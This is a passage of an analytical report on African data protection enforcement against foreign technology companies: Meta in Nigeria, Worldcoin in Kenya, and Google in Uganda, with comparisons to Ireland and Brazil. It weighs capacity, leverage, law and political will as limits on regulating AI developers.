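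Kenya's 2024/25 annual report, which the Office of the Auditor-General published with its audit, gives conflicting counts of the notices the data protection office issued. The text lists 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices, but a table lists 16 and 20. The table's figure for penalty notices is probably a running total, which makes seven the better figure for the year. According to allAfrica, Commissioner Kassait said in January 2026 that the office had issued 20 penalty notices since the law took effect, and some of those date from 2023.

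If that is right, the office issued no penalty notices between July 2025 and late January 2026, unless Kassait was using an old total. She gave a total of 134 enforcement notices, which is compatible with either 53 or 16 in 2024/25, so it doesn't settle which of those figures is right.

By January 2026 the office had received 9,061 complaints and issued 357 determinations, 184 compensation orders and the 20 penalty notices. That is about one penalty notice for every 450 complaints. This ratio is only a rough guide to a company's risk of being fined, since many complaints were probably minor and several often concerned the same lender. The office has issued about nine times as many compensation orders as fines, and compensation orders have no upper limit.

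### Who paid

Kenya's office received KSh 754,454 in fines and penalties in 2024/25, less than half of what it had demanded from the nightclub alone. If all of it came from that year's seven penalty notices, the average payment was about KSh 108,000, or 2 per cent of the maximum. The accounts for 2023/24, the year of the nightclub's fine, list no receipts from fines, although the Act requires companies to pay fines to the office itself. The office may have recorded some payments with registration fees, and some companies may have appealed or still owed the money when the year ended. The office did not develop an execution policy, presumably for enforcing its decisions, until 2024/25.

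The accounts do not record compensation, which companies pay directly to complainants. Successful complainants have a reason to press for their money, so companies may well pay compensation more often than fines.

South Africa publishes more about individual cases. At the end of August 2026, its regulator reported the status of its five largest fines, according to BusinessTech, and it has since added a sixth.

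| Organisation | Fine | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | R5 million | In dispute; the department went to court in September 2023 |
| Department of Basic Education | R5 million | High Court set it aside in December 2025; still before the courts |
| Blouberg Local Municipality | R500,000, halved by a judge | Regulator trying to recover the money |
| Electoral Commission | R100,000 | Paid |
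| Lancet Laboratories | About R100,000 | Paid |
| First National Bank | R1 million | Issued in October 2026 |

Two of the first five organisations fined have paid, but they account for only about R200,000 (2 per cent) of the R10.7 million the regulator originally demanded. Small fines may not be worth contesting. Both R5 million fines went to government departments, which contest fines with public money and do not lose customers by doing so. These cases are therefore a poor guide to whether a private company would pay that much.

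First National Bank will be a better test, because it is one of the country's four biggest banks. *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that a fault in the bank's mobile app exposed the personal details of 88 home loan applicants. A customer noticed the fault and reported it to the regulator. The R1 million fine is about R11,400 per applicant.

The Department of Justice's fine came to no more than R20 for each person affected. A cyberattack in 2021 exposed the data of over 250,000 people, and in May 2023 the regulator gave the department 31 days to take steps such as renewing its antivirus licences. The department neither complied nor appealed, according to SAnews' *Information Regulator fines Justice Department*, and the regulator fined it in July 2023. The department then asked the High Court to review the fine, according to the law firm Michalsons. For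 a company with a million South African users, even the maximum fine would come to only R10 a user.

### Two cases in court

The regulator's worst defeat came over the publication of final school examination (matric) results in newspapers. In November 2024 it ordered the Department of Basic Education to stop publishing them this way. The department did not promise to stop, so the regulator fined it R5 million. The department had 30 days from 23 December to pay, agree to pay in instalments or choose a criminal trial (Information Regulator, 2025).

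In December 2025 three High Court judges set aside the order and the fine, according to the Information Regulator's *The Regulator to study the court judgment* (2025). They found that publishing results under examination numbers, without names, was enough to protect the pupils' privacy. Venter's *High Court* (2025) reports that the judges rejected as unrealistic the argument that pupils would memorise each other's numbers. Moyo's *Information Regulator flunks matric results appeal* (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 the court refused the regulator permission to appeal, finding no reasonable prospect of success. The regulator could still petition the Supreme Court of Appeal.

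The regulator lost this case because the judges disagreed with it about what the law protects. A lack of money doesn't explain the defeat well, since the regulator investigated, decided and defended its decision. More experienced lawyers might have advised it to pick a stronger case, though, such as one in which names appeared beside the results.

The regulator won the smallest of its disputed cases. Blouberg, a municipality in northern South Africa, published an employee's personal information on its website. It took the information down but ignored both the regulator's order and the R500,000 fine. The regulator can ask a court to turn an unpaid fine into a court order, and in April 2026 it obtained one. The judge cut the fine to R250,000 because the breach affected one person, the municipality had removed the information and this was its first violation (Information Regulator, 2026).

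A frontier developer could use two of the same arguments, since it could fix a fault quickly and would probably have no earlier violations in the country. At the end of August, nearly five months after the order, the regulator was still trying to recover the money. Blouberg has a bank account and property in South Africa, but a developer that sells its services from abroad may have nothing there for the regulator to seize.

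## What happened when African regulators took on foreign technology companies?

Nigeria has spent five years trying to make Meta, the Californian owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, pay fines or change how it treats Nigerian users. Three Nigerian agencies have fined the company a total of about $290 million. A court struck down one fine, and the agency that imposed another waived it. In September 2026 Meta was still negotiating over the third and largest fine, of $220 million.

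Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), imposed that fine after a joint investigation with the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (Raji, 2026) cites it as an example of data protection enforcement. The case did concern data protection, although the data protection authority did not issue the fine. That authority also brought its own case against Meta, with a very different outcome.

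### The $220 million fine

On 4 January 2021 WhatsApp told its users to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February if they wanted to keep using the app. The policy changed how businesses could use WhatsApp, what data they could collect and with whom they could share it. The Nigerian authorities could easily detect the change because the evidence appeared on every user's phone. The consumer commission began investigating in May 2021 and notified Meta a month later, according to *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), an analysis by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19.

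The commission sent notices directly to the American companies, WhatsApp LLC and Meta Platforms Inc., according to the law firm Templars' *Client Alert ARCON Suit and FCCPC Order* (2024). It relied on the competition and consumer protection act of 2018 and the data protection regulation that preceded the 2023 Act.

Nigeria's investigation of Meta took 38 months. The consumer protection commission borrowed technical staff from the National Information Technology Development Agency, so it did not have to hire its own. Some of the breaches needed little technical skill to prove. Meta had not filed a compulsory data protection audit for two years, nor hired one of the licensed firms that carry out such audits, according to ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection*. An official could confirm both facts from the regulators' own files. The commission also found that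 Meta treated Nigerians worse than users elsewhere, which it could check by comparing Meta's terms in different places. JURIST's *Nigeria consumer protection agency fines Meta $220M for data privacy violations* (2024) lists this among five violations, along with sharing data without authorisation and abusing a dominant market position.

In April 2024 Meta proposed remedies, which the commission judged inadequate. The commission's final order, dated 18 July 2024, imposed the fine and required Meta to show WhatsApp users a screen where they could agree or refuse to share additional data with third parties. Both commissions had to approve the screen in advance. ARTICLE 19 suggested that Meta might treat the fine as a cost of doing business in Nigeria, and thought the changes to Meta's conduct were more significant, though hard to monitor.

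Meta appealed to the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal, which hears challenges to the commission's decisions. On 25 April 2025, nine months after the order, the tribunal upheld the fine and nearly all the rest, according to the FCCPC (2025). The judges held that the commission could act on privacy even though another agency regulates it, and that it had given Meta a fair hearing. They set aside one of the commission's orders for lack of a legal basis. They also awarded the commission $35,000 for its investigation, which is less than $1,000 for each month it lasted and surely covers only part of the cost.

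The tribunal told Meta to return immediately to its 2016 data-sharing policy and to stop passing Nigerian users' WhatsApp data to Facebook and others without consent, according to 21st Century Chronicle (2025). Meta had to pay by 29 June 2025, 60 days from 30 April, and confirm its compliance by 1 July.

Meta threatened to leave Nigeria after the 2024 order, according to ARTICLE 19's *Meta decision a vital step for competition and safeguarding rights*. In 2025 it told a court that it "may be forced to effectively shut down the Facebook and Instagram services" in Nigeria, the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM (2025) reported. The filing did not mention WhatsApp, although the $220 million case began with WhatsApp's privacy policy. News Central's *Meta Threatens to Shut Down Facebook, Instagram in Nigeria* reports that Meta's main grievance was with the data protection commission. The 2025 threat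 was therefore probably a response more to that commission's orders than to the $220 million fine.

Leaving Nigeria would have hurt both Meta and Nigerians. More than 51 million Nigerians, over a fifth of the population, use Facebook, and many small businesses find their customers there. In African Business' *Meta’s Nigerian future in doubt after $280m fines* (2025), Lagos technology lawyer Rotimi Ogunyemi described Meta's threat to leave as tactical pressure, because Nigeria is the company's largest African market. Facebook and Instagram were still operating in Nigeria in 2026, which is consistent with his view.

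Meta had still not settled the matter more than fourteen months after the payment deadline. *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reported on 14 September that the company was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the consumer commission after losing its first appeal. The commission has therefore completed every step of the enforcement chain except the last. A deal could reduce the fine, loosen the orders on data sharing, or both.

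Nigeria's advertising regulator did worse, even though it fined a local company, Facebook Nigeria Operations Limited. The fine was ₦60 billion, and is probably the penalty that African Business puts at $37.5 million, imposed for advertisements that the regulator had not approved. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026) reports that the Federal High Court in Lagos struck it down on 18 June 2026, finding that the regulator had exceeded its legal powers and denied the company a fair hearing. A local office gives a regulator someone to pursue, but the regulator still needs the legal power to impose the fine. A presidential aide then publicly defended the judgment against the government's own regulator, according to allAfrica's *Presidential Aide's Defence of Facebook Judgment Sparks Debate* (2026).

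### The data protection commission settles

The data protection commission's own case began in 2023 with a petition from the Personal Data Protection Awareness Initiative, a Nigerian non-governmental organisation. The commission opened an investigation on 20 September 2023 into how Meta uses personal data to target advertisements. It exchanged letters with Meta and met its representatives several times. After 17 months, less than half the time the consumer commission took, it issued 58 pages of final orders on 18 February 2025, including a "remedial fee" of $32.8 million.

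If the fee was within the 2023 Act's limit of 2 per cent of annual gross revenue, Meta's relevant revenue had to be at least $1.64 billion. That is about $27 for each of the 60 million Nigerians whose data the case concerned, probably far more than advertisers pay to reach them. The commission may therefore have counted revenue from outside Nigeria. A judgment could have decided whether the Act allows this.

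Meta went to the Federal High Court in Abuja and argued that the commission had denied it a fair hearing. On 4 March the judge refused to suspend the orders while the case went on. He was due to rule on 3 October 2025, but that day the two sides announced that they had agreed to settle. They signed an agreement on 30 October, and the court adopted it as a judgment on 3 November.

The terms stayed out of the press until allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) carried an investigation by the newspaper Premium Times, which had obtained certified copies. A comparison of the orders with the settlement shows how much the commission gave up:

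| Orders of February 2025 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pay $32.8 million | No payment to the state; Meta pays the commission's lawyers |
| Get express consent before using personal data for targeted advertising | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Assess how its algorithms affect human rights and democracy in Nigeria | Meet the Act's requirements on impact assessments |
| Send no data abroad without the commission's approval | Provide safeguards for transfers abroad |
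| Stop collecting data about people who do not use its services | No specific term |
| Give Nigerian users and businesses opportunities similar to those in Europe and the United States | No term |

Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, pointed out to Premium Times that the Act already required nearly everything in the second column. Meta also promised to use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its safeguards, but that promise is hard to enforce because nobody can say exactly when the company has broken it. Neither side admitted wrongdoing.

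One conflicting account, *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* from PPC Land, a site that covers the advertising industry, reports that Meta paid the fee. But the clauses it quotes release Meta from all "debts" and "liabilities" in the matter. Olumide Babalola, a Lagos privacy lawyer who also obtained a certified copy, found no payment in the terms (Babalola, in *META and NDPC’S Consent Judgment*). He allowed for an undisclosed arrangement, but without evidence of one, Meta probably paid the state nothing.

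The commission's spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, defended the settlement as a way to correct breaches without relying only on fines, and said the commission wants to promote businesses, not spoil them. American pressure may also have contributed to the settlement. In February 2025, the month the commission issued its orders, the White House told American agencies to prepare tariffs and other measures against foreign regulations that burden American companies.

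Another group of lawyers, the Data Privacy Lawyers Association of Nigeria, asked the court to suspend the consent judgment, alleging a lack of transparency and fraud. According to Lawyard's *Data Privacy Lawyers Move to Halt Meta–NDPC Consent Judgment*, Meta's lawyers refused to accept the court papers.

### The programme that Meta funds

In June 2026 the data protection commission launched the Meta-Supported Initiatives for Data Protection. Meta had agreed to support this two-year programme as part of the settlement, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). The programme covers research, public awareness campaigns for vulnerable groups, and training for data protection officers and for the licensed firms that help organisations comply with the law. ITWeb Africa's *Meta backs NDPC in landmark privacy initiative* reports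 that Meta is funding the programme. Its aims include strengthening "regulatory capacity", according to BusinessDay's *As NDPC tightens grip on data protection*.

This gives the commission a conflict of interest. Lawyard reports that the $32.8 million would have gone to the federal government, so the commission would not have gained from collecting it. The programme pays for work that the commission wants done and would otherwise have to fund itself or leave undone. An underfunded authority therefore has a reason to prefer such a programme to a fine, even when the fine would do more to deter the next breach.

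The commission's conflict of interest continues after the settlement. If it received a serious new complaint about Instagram in 2027, it would have to investigate Meta while still running a programme that Meta sponsors. Meta is also helping to train the licensed compliance firms, one of which it was supposed to hire. This does not prove that the commission will treat Meta leniently, but if it dropped a case, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the decision was sound or a favour.

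Under the settlement, the commission may not "initiate new proceedings or issue new orders concerning the Matters", which the parties defined by reference to Meta's lawsuit. The commission maintains that nothing in the settlement limits its statutory powers. If Meta goes on targeting advertisements in the way the commission condemned in 2025, it can argue that this is the same matter, and the commission can reply that each new use of personal data is a new act. A court would have to decide, and the commission would first have to be willing to sue.

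The commission has continued to investigate other companies. In early 2026 it was looking into an e-commerce platform over online surveillance and cross-border data transfers, according to Tech Hive Advisory. Tracy Keshi, who works on technology policy at a Nigerian journalism centre, told Premium Times that the settlement at least shows the commission can get commitments from a large platform. She also warned that other companies may conclude that they can negotiate their penalties away.

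There would have been much less conflict of interest if Meta had paid a fixed sum at the start to a body outside the commission, and that body had chosen the projects. The commission would then have lost nothing by opening another case.

### Six applicants in Lagos

Private litigants were not parties to the settlement. On 21 December 2025, seven weeks after the court approved it, a Nigerian rights organisation and five individuals drafted a claim against Meta over targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Babalola, the settlement's critic, is listed as one of the organisation's trustees and appeared for the applicants. They filed at the High Court of Lagos State in January 2026, and Justice A.F. Pokanu gave judgment 254 days later, on 25 September, much faster than either commission had reached a decision on Meta.

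Meta argued that it needs users' data to perform its contract with them, since they accept its terms when they sign up. The judge disagreed, holding that Meta had profiled the applicants without a lawful basis and had sent their data abroad without authorisation (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The data protection commission had made similar findings in February 2025 and then set them aside.

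The court ordered Meta to stop processing the applicants' data unlawfully. It also gave the company eight weeks, until 20 November 2026, to file a sworn statement that its Nigerian operations comply with the Act. This second order could benefit all Nigerian users, not only the six applicants. But the judgment is open to appeal, and the sworn statement would be only Meta's own account of its compliance.

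The applicants asked for $200 million and received $100,000, or about $16,700 each if they share it equally. Awards of that size to about 13,000 users would cost Meta as much as the consumer commission's fine, though higher courts might well reduce such awards long before the total got that high.

That same month, a court in Imo State dismissed a $25 million claim against Meta. The judge held that the applicant had not produced enough evidence that Meta had violated her privacy or processed her data unlawfully (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Imo*). The Lagos case depended largely on the legal question of whether accepting standard terms justifies profiling, and those terms were public. It is much harder for a claimant to prove what a company did inside its own systems.

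### Worldcoin in Kenya

Worldcoin offered people cryptocurrency for a scan of their irises. It used the scans to check that each account belonged to a different person. In July 2023 crowds queued in Nairobi for tokens worth about KSh 7,000, or $50. Kenya's data protection office had told Worldcoin in May to stop collecting this data, but the company carried on. The scanning ended on 2 August, when the interior ministry suspended the project.

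The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates on the constitution, took the matter to the High Court. In May 2025 the court held that the company had collected the data unlawfully because it had not properly assessed the risks and had induced people to consent by paying them. The court gave the company seven days to delete the data under the data protection office's supervision. In its survey of January and February 2026, more than seven months after that deadline, Tech Hive Advisory reported that the office had confirmed the deletion.

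Kenya's case against Worldcoin went further than the other cases against foreign companies. The company stopped collecting data, and the data protection office confirmed that what it had collected was deleted. Enforcement worked partly because Worldcoin needed scanning devices, staff and venues in Nairobi, which the interior ministry could shut down. A chatbot can reach users in Kenya without any of these.

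The deletion is harder to verify than the suspension, which anyone in Nairobi could confirm by seeing that the queues had gone. To check whether a copy of the database remains on a server abroad, the office must rely on the company's records or on an inspection by someone with access to its systems. An order to delete personal data from an AI developer's training set would raise the same problem, and the developer might also have to retrain the model.

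### Jurisdiction over a company abroad

Companies without an office in a country often argue that its law does not apply to them or that its courts cannot hear the case. Meta has lost this argument repeatedly in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions. Meta replied that it was neither resident nor trading in Kenya. A labour court ruled in February 2023 that the case could proceed against Meta, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the company's appeal in September 2024.

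The second case concerns the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. The petitioners, who include the son of a murdered Ethiopian professor, allege that Facebook's algorithms promoted posts that incited violence. They sued in Nairobi in December 2022 because Facebook's moderators for the region worked there. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

In each case, about 28 months passed between the filing and the later ruling, and none of these rulings decided whether Meta had done anything wrong. Well-funded claimants can wait that long more easily than a regulator with late funding and high staff turnover.

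In July 2025, Uganda's data protection office ruled that it had jurisdiction over Google and gave the company 30 days to register as a data controller. Four Ugandans had complained that Google handled their data without the registration the law requires. Google objected that it had no physical presence in the country, but Uganda's Act covers organisations abroad that process Ugandan citizens' data.

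Registration gives the office a named contact and an address where it can send later complaints, though it does not change what Google does with anyone's data. The office can check compliance in its own register, which makes this order easier to verify than most orders against a foreign company.

South Africa's Information Regulator objected to the same WhatsApp policy that led to the Nigerian fine. It complained in 2021 that WhatsApp protected users in the European Union better than South Africans, although South African law sets similar standards. It did not issue an enforcement notice ordering WhatsApp to comply until 2024. The notice carried no fine, in keeping with the regulator's practice of fining only those who ignore an order. Nigeria's consumer commission took about as long over the policy but also imposed a fine.

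Even when a country's law covers a foreign company, a regulator or claimant must still serve legal papers on it. In the Lagos suit, the applicants gave Meta's address as an office tower in Ikoyi, a business district. Meta responded that it is a Delaware company based in Menlo Park, California, and had never advertised an office at that address. It also raised a preliminary objection, but the judge decided the case anyway. When the Nigerian lawyers' association challenged the settlement, the lawyers who had represented Meta in the settled case refused to accept service.

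Officials in Abuja or Kampala would need an American court's help to seize property in California, and whether they could get it depends partly on the type of award. A California statute lets the state's courts enforce foreign money judgments, but not fines or other penalties. Nigeria's consumer commission therefore could not use it to collect its $220 million fine. The six Lagos applicants might be able to use it to collect their $100,000, because damages compensate a victim. The Nigerian state would have to collect the fine from Meta's assets or income in Nigeria, or persuade the company to pay.

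### The missing case against an AI developer

None of these actions concerns a chatbot or the data a developer used to train a model. Tech Hive Advisory's survey of January and February 2026 lists enforcement against schools, a hospital and universities, among others. The next issue, Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026), adds a microfinance bank and digital lenders. Neither includes an action by an African authority against an AI developer. Since both issues also track AI governance country by country, they suggest that such cases are at most rare, but they cover only four months and could have missed a less public case.

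The closest approaches to enforcement against a foreign AI developer were a joint statement and a private petition. In February 2026 the heads of data protection authorities in 61 countries, including Burkina Faso, Cape Verde, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius and Nigeria, signed a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people. They called on technology companies to build safeguards into their models, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. In Kenya a private citizen filed a petition against the telecoms company Safaricom over its large-scale use of AI. Safaricom is a deployer headquartered in Nairobi, so a Kenyan court could easily exercise jurisdiction over it.

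Nigeria's data protection commission has announced that it will also use organisations' annual compliance audits to check AI-related duties. This could work for banks and hospitals. The audits are a weaker tool against foreign developers, since Meta, which has tens of millions of Nigerian users, went two years without filing one.

In its case against Meta, the commission came closest to imposing a duty on a developer when it ordered the company to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and democracy in Nigeria. This meant examining the system itself as well as the data that went into it. The settlement dropped that order, so nobody found out whether the commission could have made Meta produce the assessment or whether the commission's staff could have judged it.

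The table gives, for each case, the step of the enforcement chain at which it succeeded or stalled.

| Case | How the breach came to light | Order or ruling | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's consumer commission and Meta | WhatsApp's message to its users | $220 million fine; return to 2016 data sharing | Survived appeal; stalled at collection, with settlement talks in September 2026 |
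| Nigeria's data protection commission and Meta | Petition from an organisation | $32.8 million fee; consent for targeted advertising | Stalled at appeal; the commission set aside its own orders |
| Nigeria's advertising regulator and Facebook Nigeria | Unapproved advertisements | ₦60 billion penalty | Failed at appeal |
| Private suit in Lagos | Users' own complaint | $100,000 in damages; sworn statement of compliance due by 20 November 2026 | Succeeded at decision; open to appeal |
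| Private suit in Imo State | User's own complaint | Claim dismissed | Failed at decision, for lack of evidence |
| Kenya and Worldcoin | Public queues | Suspension; deletion of iris data | Succeeded at every step, after the company ignored an earlier order |
| Two private suits against Meta in Kenya | Moderator's account; posts on Facebook | Kenyan courts may hear the cases | Succeeded at jurisdiction, after about 28 months each |
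| Uganda and Google | Complaint from four people | Register within 30 days | Succeeded at jurisdiction and decision |
| South Africa and WhatsApp | WhatsApp's message to its users | Enforcement notice without a fine | Reached a decision after about three years |

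## Is it capacity that binds, or leverage, law or political will?

Three Nigerian agencies pursued Meta in the same period, with different results. The advertising regulator had exceeded its legal powers and lost in court. The data protection commission waived its fee and accepted a programme that Meta funds, while the consumer commission won its appeal but has not yet been paid. Meta had the same business to lose in Nigeria each time, so leverage alone cannot explain the difference.

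More investigators would probably not have changed the outcome of any of these cases. More money might have changed one, because a better-funded data protection commission would have had less need for Meta's programme. A shortage of money can therefore weaken an authority's will to enforce as well as its ability. But three cases against one company can't show how often each shortage matters, so the comparison has to include countries other than Nigeria.

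### Litigation budgets

The argument that capacity is the binding constraint is most convincing for litigation. South Africa's Information Regulator plans on "settling matters and abiding where necessary" if its budget cannot cover a case. In South African legal usage, to abide is to accept the court's decision without arguing the case. Public bodies have a reason to exaggerate their lack of funds when they ask for money, but this admission is more believable than most because companies can also read the plan and may hold out as a result.

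A regulator that loses in court may also have to pay the other side's lawyers as well as its own. When the High Court upheld the education department's appeal over the publication of exam results, it awarded the department costs, which normally means the loser pays at least part of the winner's legal bill.

Suppose a case costs each side R2 million, the loser pays both bills, and the regulator has a 60 per cent chance of winning an appeal against a R10 million fine. A company that appeals has a 60 per cent chance of paying R14 million, so it expects to lose R8.4 million. That is less than the fine, so it appeals. The regulator's expected legal bill is only R1.6 million, but if it loses the case it has to pay R4 million. Its data protection division has less than a quarter of that left for the year after salaries, so a cautious manager might settle a case that the regulator would probably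 win.

A small authority with a single big case cannot absorb a defeat as a large one with dozens of cases could, but the government could solve much of this problem with a reserve for lost cases. In the example, the reserve would pay out about $90,000 per case on average, far less than the cost of doubling the regulator's staff.

So far this is an untested prediction for foreign companies, because the South African regulator has not had to defend a fine against one. Its worst defeat at home came from a disagreement over what the law protects.

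### Ireland's slow start

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the usual example of a well-funded regulator that was slow to act. When a company operates across the European Union, the data protection authority in the country of its main European office leads cases against it. Google, Meta, TikTok and Twitter all had theirs in Ireland. By 2020 the commission had a budget of about €17 million ($19 million), roughly three times that of the Kenyan or South African authority. That was almost $4 per inhabitant, compared with 12 cents in Kenya. The EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, but the commission did not fine any of these companies until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000.

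The Irish case is weaker evidence against the capacity explanation than it looks. Ireland's commission was supervising these companies on behalf of about 450 million people across the EU, so its budget came to about 4 cents a person. Kenya spends more per person, so by that measure the Irish commission was underfunded too.

The size of the fines issued by Ireland's Data Protection Commission is evidence that something besides funding mattered. The commission first proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data. Other European authorities objected, their joint board ordered a reassessment, and the final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million. In 2023 the commission proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of European data to the United States. The board insisted on one, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

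Between the drafts and the final decisions, there was a change in which regulators had a say in how severe the penalties should be. The evidence and the legal maximum stayed the same, and no new budget explains the increase in penalties. Irish officials may have sincerely read the law more leniently than their colleagues, but Ireland also depends on these companies for jobs and tax, so the companies may have leverage over the regulator's own state. An African government that hopes to attract a data centre or a regional headquarters could face the same problem on a smaller scale.

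### Does market size predict compliance better than budget?

Brazil is a useful test case because it has a small regulator and a large market. In 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI models on Brazilians' public posts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes how the Brazilian data protection authority, the ANPD, responded. The change took effect on 26 June, and the ANPD ordered Meta to stop on 2 July. It rejected Meta's first request to lift the order, but on 30 August it accepted a compliance plan and let the training resume, except on the data of people under 18.

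The ANPD had few staff for a country of about 212 million people. Its president, Ortunho Junior (2025), gives the 2024 total as 141 in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*. The agency had started with 36 posts and borrowed all its staff from other public bodies. It had permission to hire 213 temporary employees, who were expected to arrive in 2026, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026).

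| | Brazil | South Africa | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 141 | 112 | about 100 |
| Staff per million inhabitants | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Foreign case | Meta's AI training | WhatsApp's privacy policy | Worldcoin's iris scans |
| Result | Training suspended for about two months, then allowed for adults with notice and an easier opt-out | Enforcement notice without a fine after about three years | Company ignored the data protection office; the interior ministry stopped the scans |

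Budgets are harder to compare. The ANPD's budget was R$23.9 million in 2024, or about $4.4 million, but this appears to exclude salaries. The budget had fallen by 37 per cent in two years, so the authority acted against Meta while its funding was shrinking.

The threat of a fine also cannot explain why Meta cooperated. Fortune (2024) reports that the ANPD set a daily penalty of R$50,000 ($8,820). If Meta had ignored the order from 2 July to 30 August, it would have owed at most about $520,000, slightly less than South Africa's maximum fine. But Brazil had 102 million active Facebook users, about twice as many as Nigeria, which gave Meta good reason to avoid a long dispute there.

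Three other things made Brazil's task easier. Meta had paused the same kind of training in Europe and the United Kingdom the month before, after objections from 11 data protection authorities (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Brazilian law also let the ANPD suspend Meta's training before finishing its investigation. Meta had announced the change itself. Ronaldo Lemos, of a technology think-tank in Rio de Janeiro, told the Associated Press that Meta was punished for being the only big company to disclose such a plan, and that others would learn to disclose less.

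Meta also gave up less than the suspension suggests. It agreed to notify Brazilian users by email and in its apps that it would train on their data, and to let them refuse, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2024). Refusing had previously taken Brazilians eight steps. European users already had such notices and an easier way to refuse. The ANPD left open whether Meta had a lawful basis for the training and what should happen to any data Meta had already used.

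These concessions were cheap because Meta had already built them for Europe. If a company makes a profit of $1 a year per user and a country's rules cost it $1 million a year to follow, it needs a million users there to make staying worthwhile. Nigeria easily has that many, but Lesotho, with about 2.3 million people, probably does not. If the company only has to switch on a feature that Europeans already have, at a cost of $50,000 a year, it needs 50,000 users. A small state's leverage therefore depends on what it asks for as well as on its population.

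The African record mostly fits this pattern. The cases against large foreign technology companies come from Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. Uganda, the least populous of the four, has about 46 million people, more than most African countries. It told Google to register, an easy request to meet, while Nigeria demanded that Meta pay hundreds of millions of dollars and change its business. Press coverage exaggerates the pattern because it seldom reports unanswered letters from small countries' regulators.

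A large population is not enough either. Ethiopia has more than twice as many people as Kenya but passed its data protection law only in 2024. Overall, market size predicts a foreign company's concessions better than a regulator's staff or budget does, but market size matters only once a country has a law and an authority willing to use it.

### Duties that do not exist

Binding law on AI is often missing. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) classed 78 per cent of frameworks in the Global South as non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North. It recorded 76 gains in enforceability between its two editions, of which the EU's AI Act alone produced 51 and only nine were in the Global South. Regulators cannot enforce the frameworks that remain voluntary, however many inspectors they have.

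Some governments have built the capacity without the law. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body set up to evaluate AI models in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on what it finds. Such a body might discover a dangerous capability and be able only to publish a report. In those countries, a short statute giving the body's findings legal force would help more than hiring more engineers.

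Two forewords to the index disagree about why there are so few binding rules. Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, blames a lack of bargaining power rather than a lack of skill, arguing that these governments depend on technology they cannot yet replace. Robert Opp, of the United Nations Development Programme, lists bargaining power alongside financing, infrastructure and the capacity to evaluate technology. Adams and colleagues counted frameworks but did not test what caused them, so their data cannot settle the disagreement.

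The history of data protection counts against the simplest version of Dhar's argument. About 44 African countries passed binding data protection laws while relying on foreign platforms and software. Juma and Faturoti attribute the more recent laws partly to a wish to join the global economy. Governments may be more willing to pass binding laws that bring trade, and nobody has yet offered African states a comparable reward for binding AI law. Still, Ethiopia's data protection law covers some uses of AI, since it requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and lets people contest them.

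Law is also the easiest of the four shortages to fix. Kenya's parliament could raise the country's fine ceiling with one amendment, but it cannot quickly add 50 million internet users. Still, Africa's 44 data protection laws have produced only a handful of cases against foreign companies, so a law by itself changes little. Enforcement cannot start without a law, and the law's terms limit what the later steps can achieve.

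### Ministers and the state as offender

Political will is hard to measure because officials seldom announce that they have decided not to enforce a law. Kenya's dispute with Worldcoin comes close to a test. The company ignored the data protection office in May 2023 but stopped when the interior ministry intervened that August. The law, the market and the office's budget were practically the same in both months, but by August the crowds had made the project a public scandal, and a ministry able to close the venues had decided to act.

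The same dependence on ministers can stop a case. Niger abolished its authority. The South African Information Regulator lists political pressure among its risks and proposes to look for partners "who will not be influenced by politics". It also worries that changes in government leadership could weaken its financial independence, and that a proposed cybersecurity commission could make its own work a lower priority. These are fears about the future, not evidence of past interference, though few public bodies would document such interference in writing.

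Governments also break data protection law themselves. TozziniFreire's *Relatório das decisões da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, a Brazilian law firm's review of decisions from 2023 and 2024, lists seven public bodies and only one private company, a telemarketing firm. Four of South Africa's six largest fines were against public bodies. This could mean that the regulators are brave enough to punish institutions that help fund them, or that public bodies are convenient targets because they cannot leave the country or deny that its law applies to them. Either way, each such case uses staff who could have investigated a foreign company.

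Data protection laws often exempt the most sensitive state activity. Juma and Faturoti point out that Kenya and Nigeria both exempt processing for national security, and that their governments disclose little about how they use the exemption. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 of 135 governments, including those of Ghana, Kenya and Uganda, had used AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy. Countries with a free press are more likely to be among the 35, because the evidence depends on someone reporting the use. But a ministry that buys surveillance software from a foreign supplier has a reason not to want its country's regulator to inspect that supplier.

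### Trade pressure

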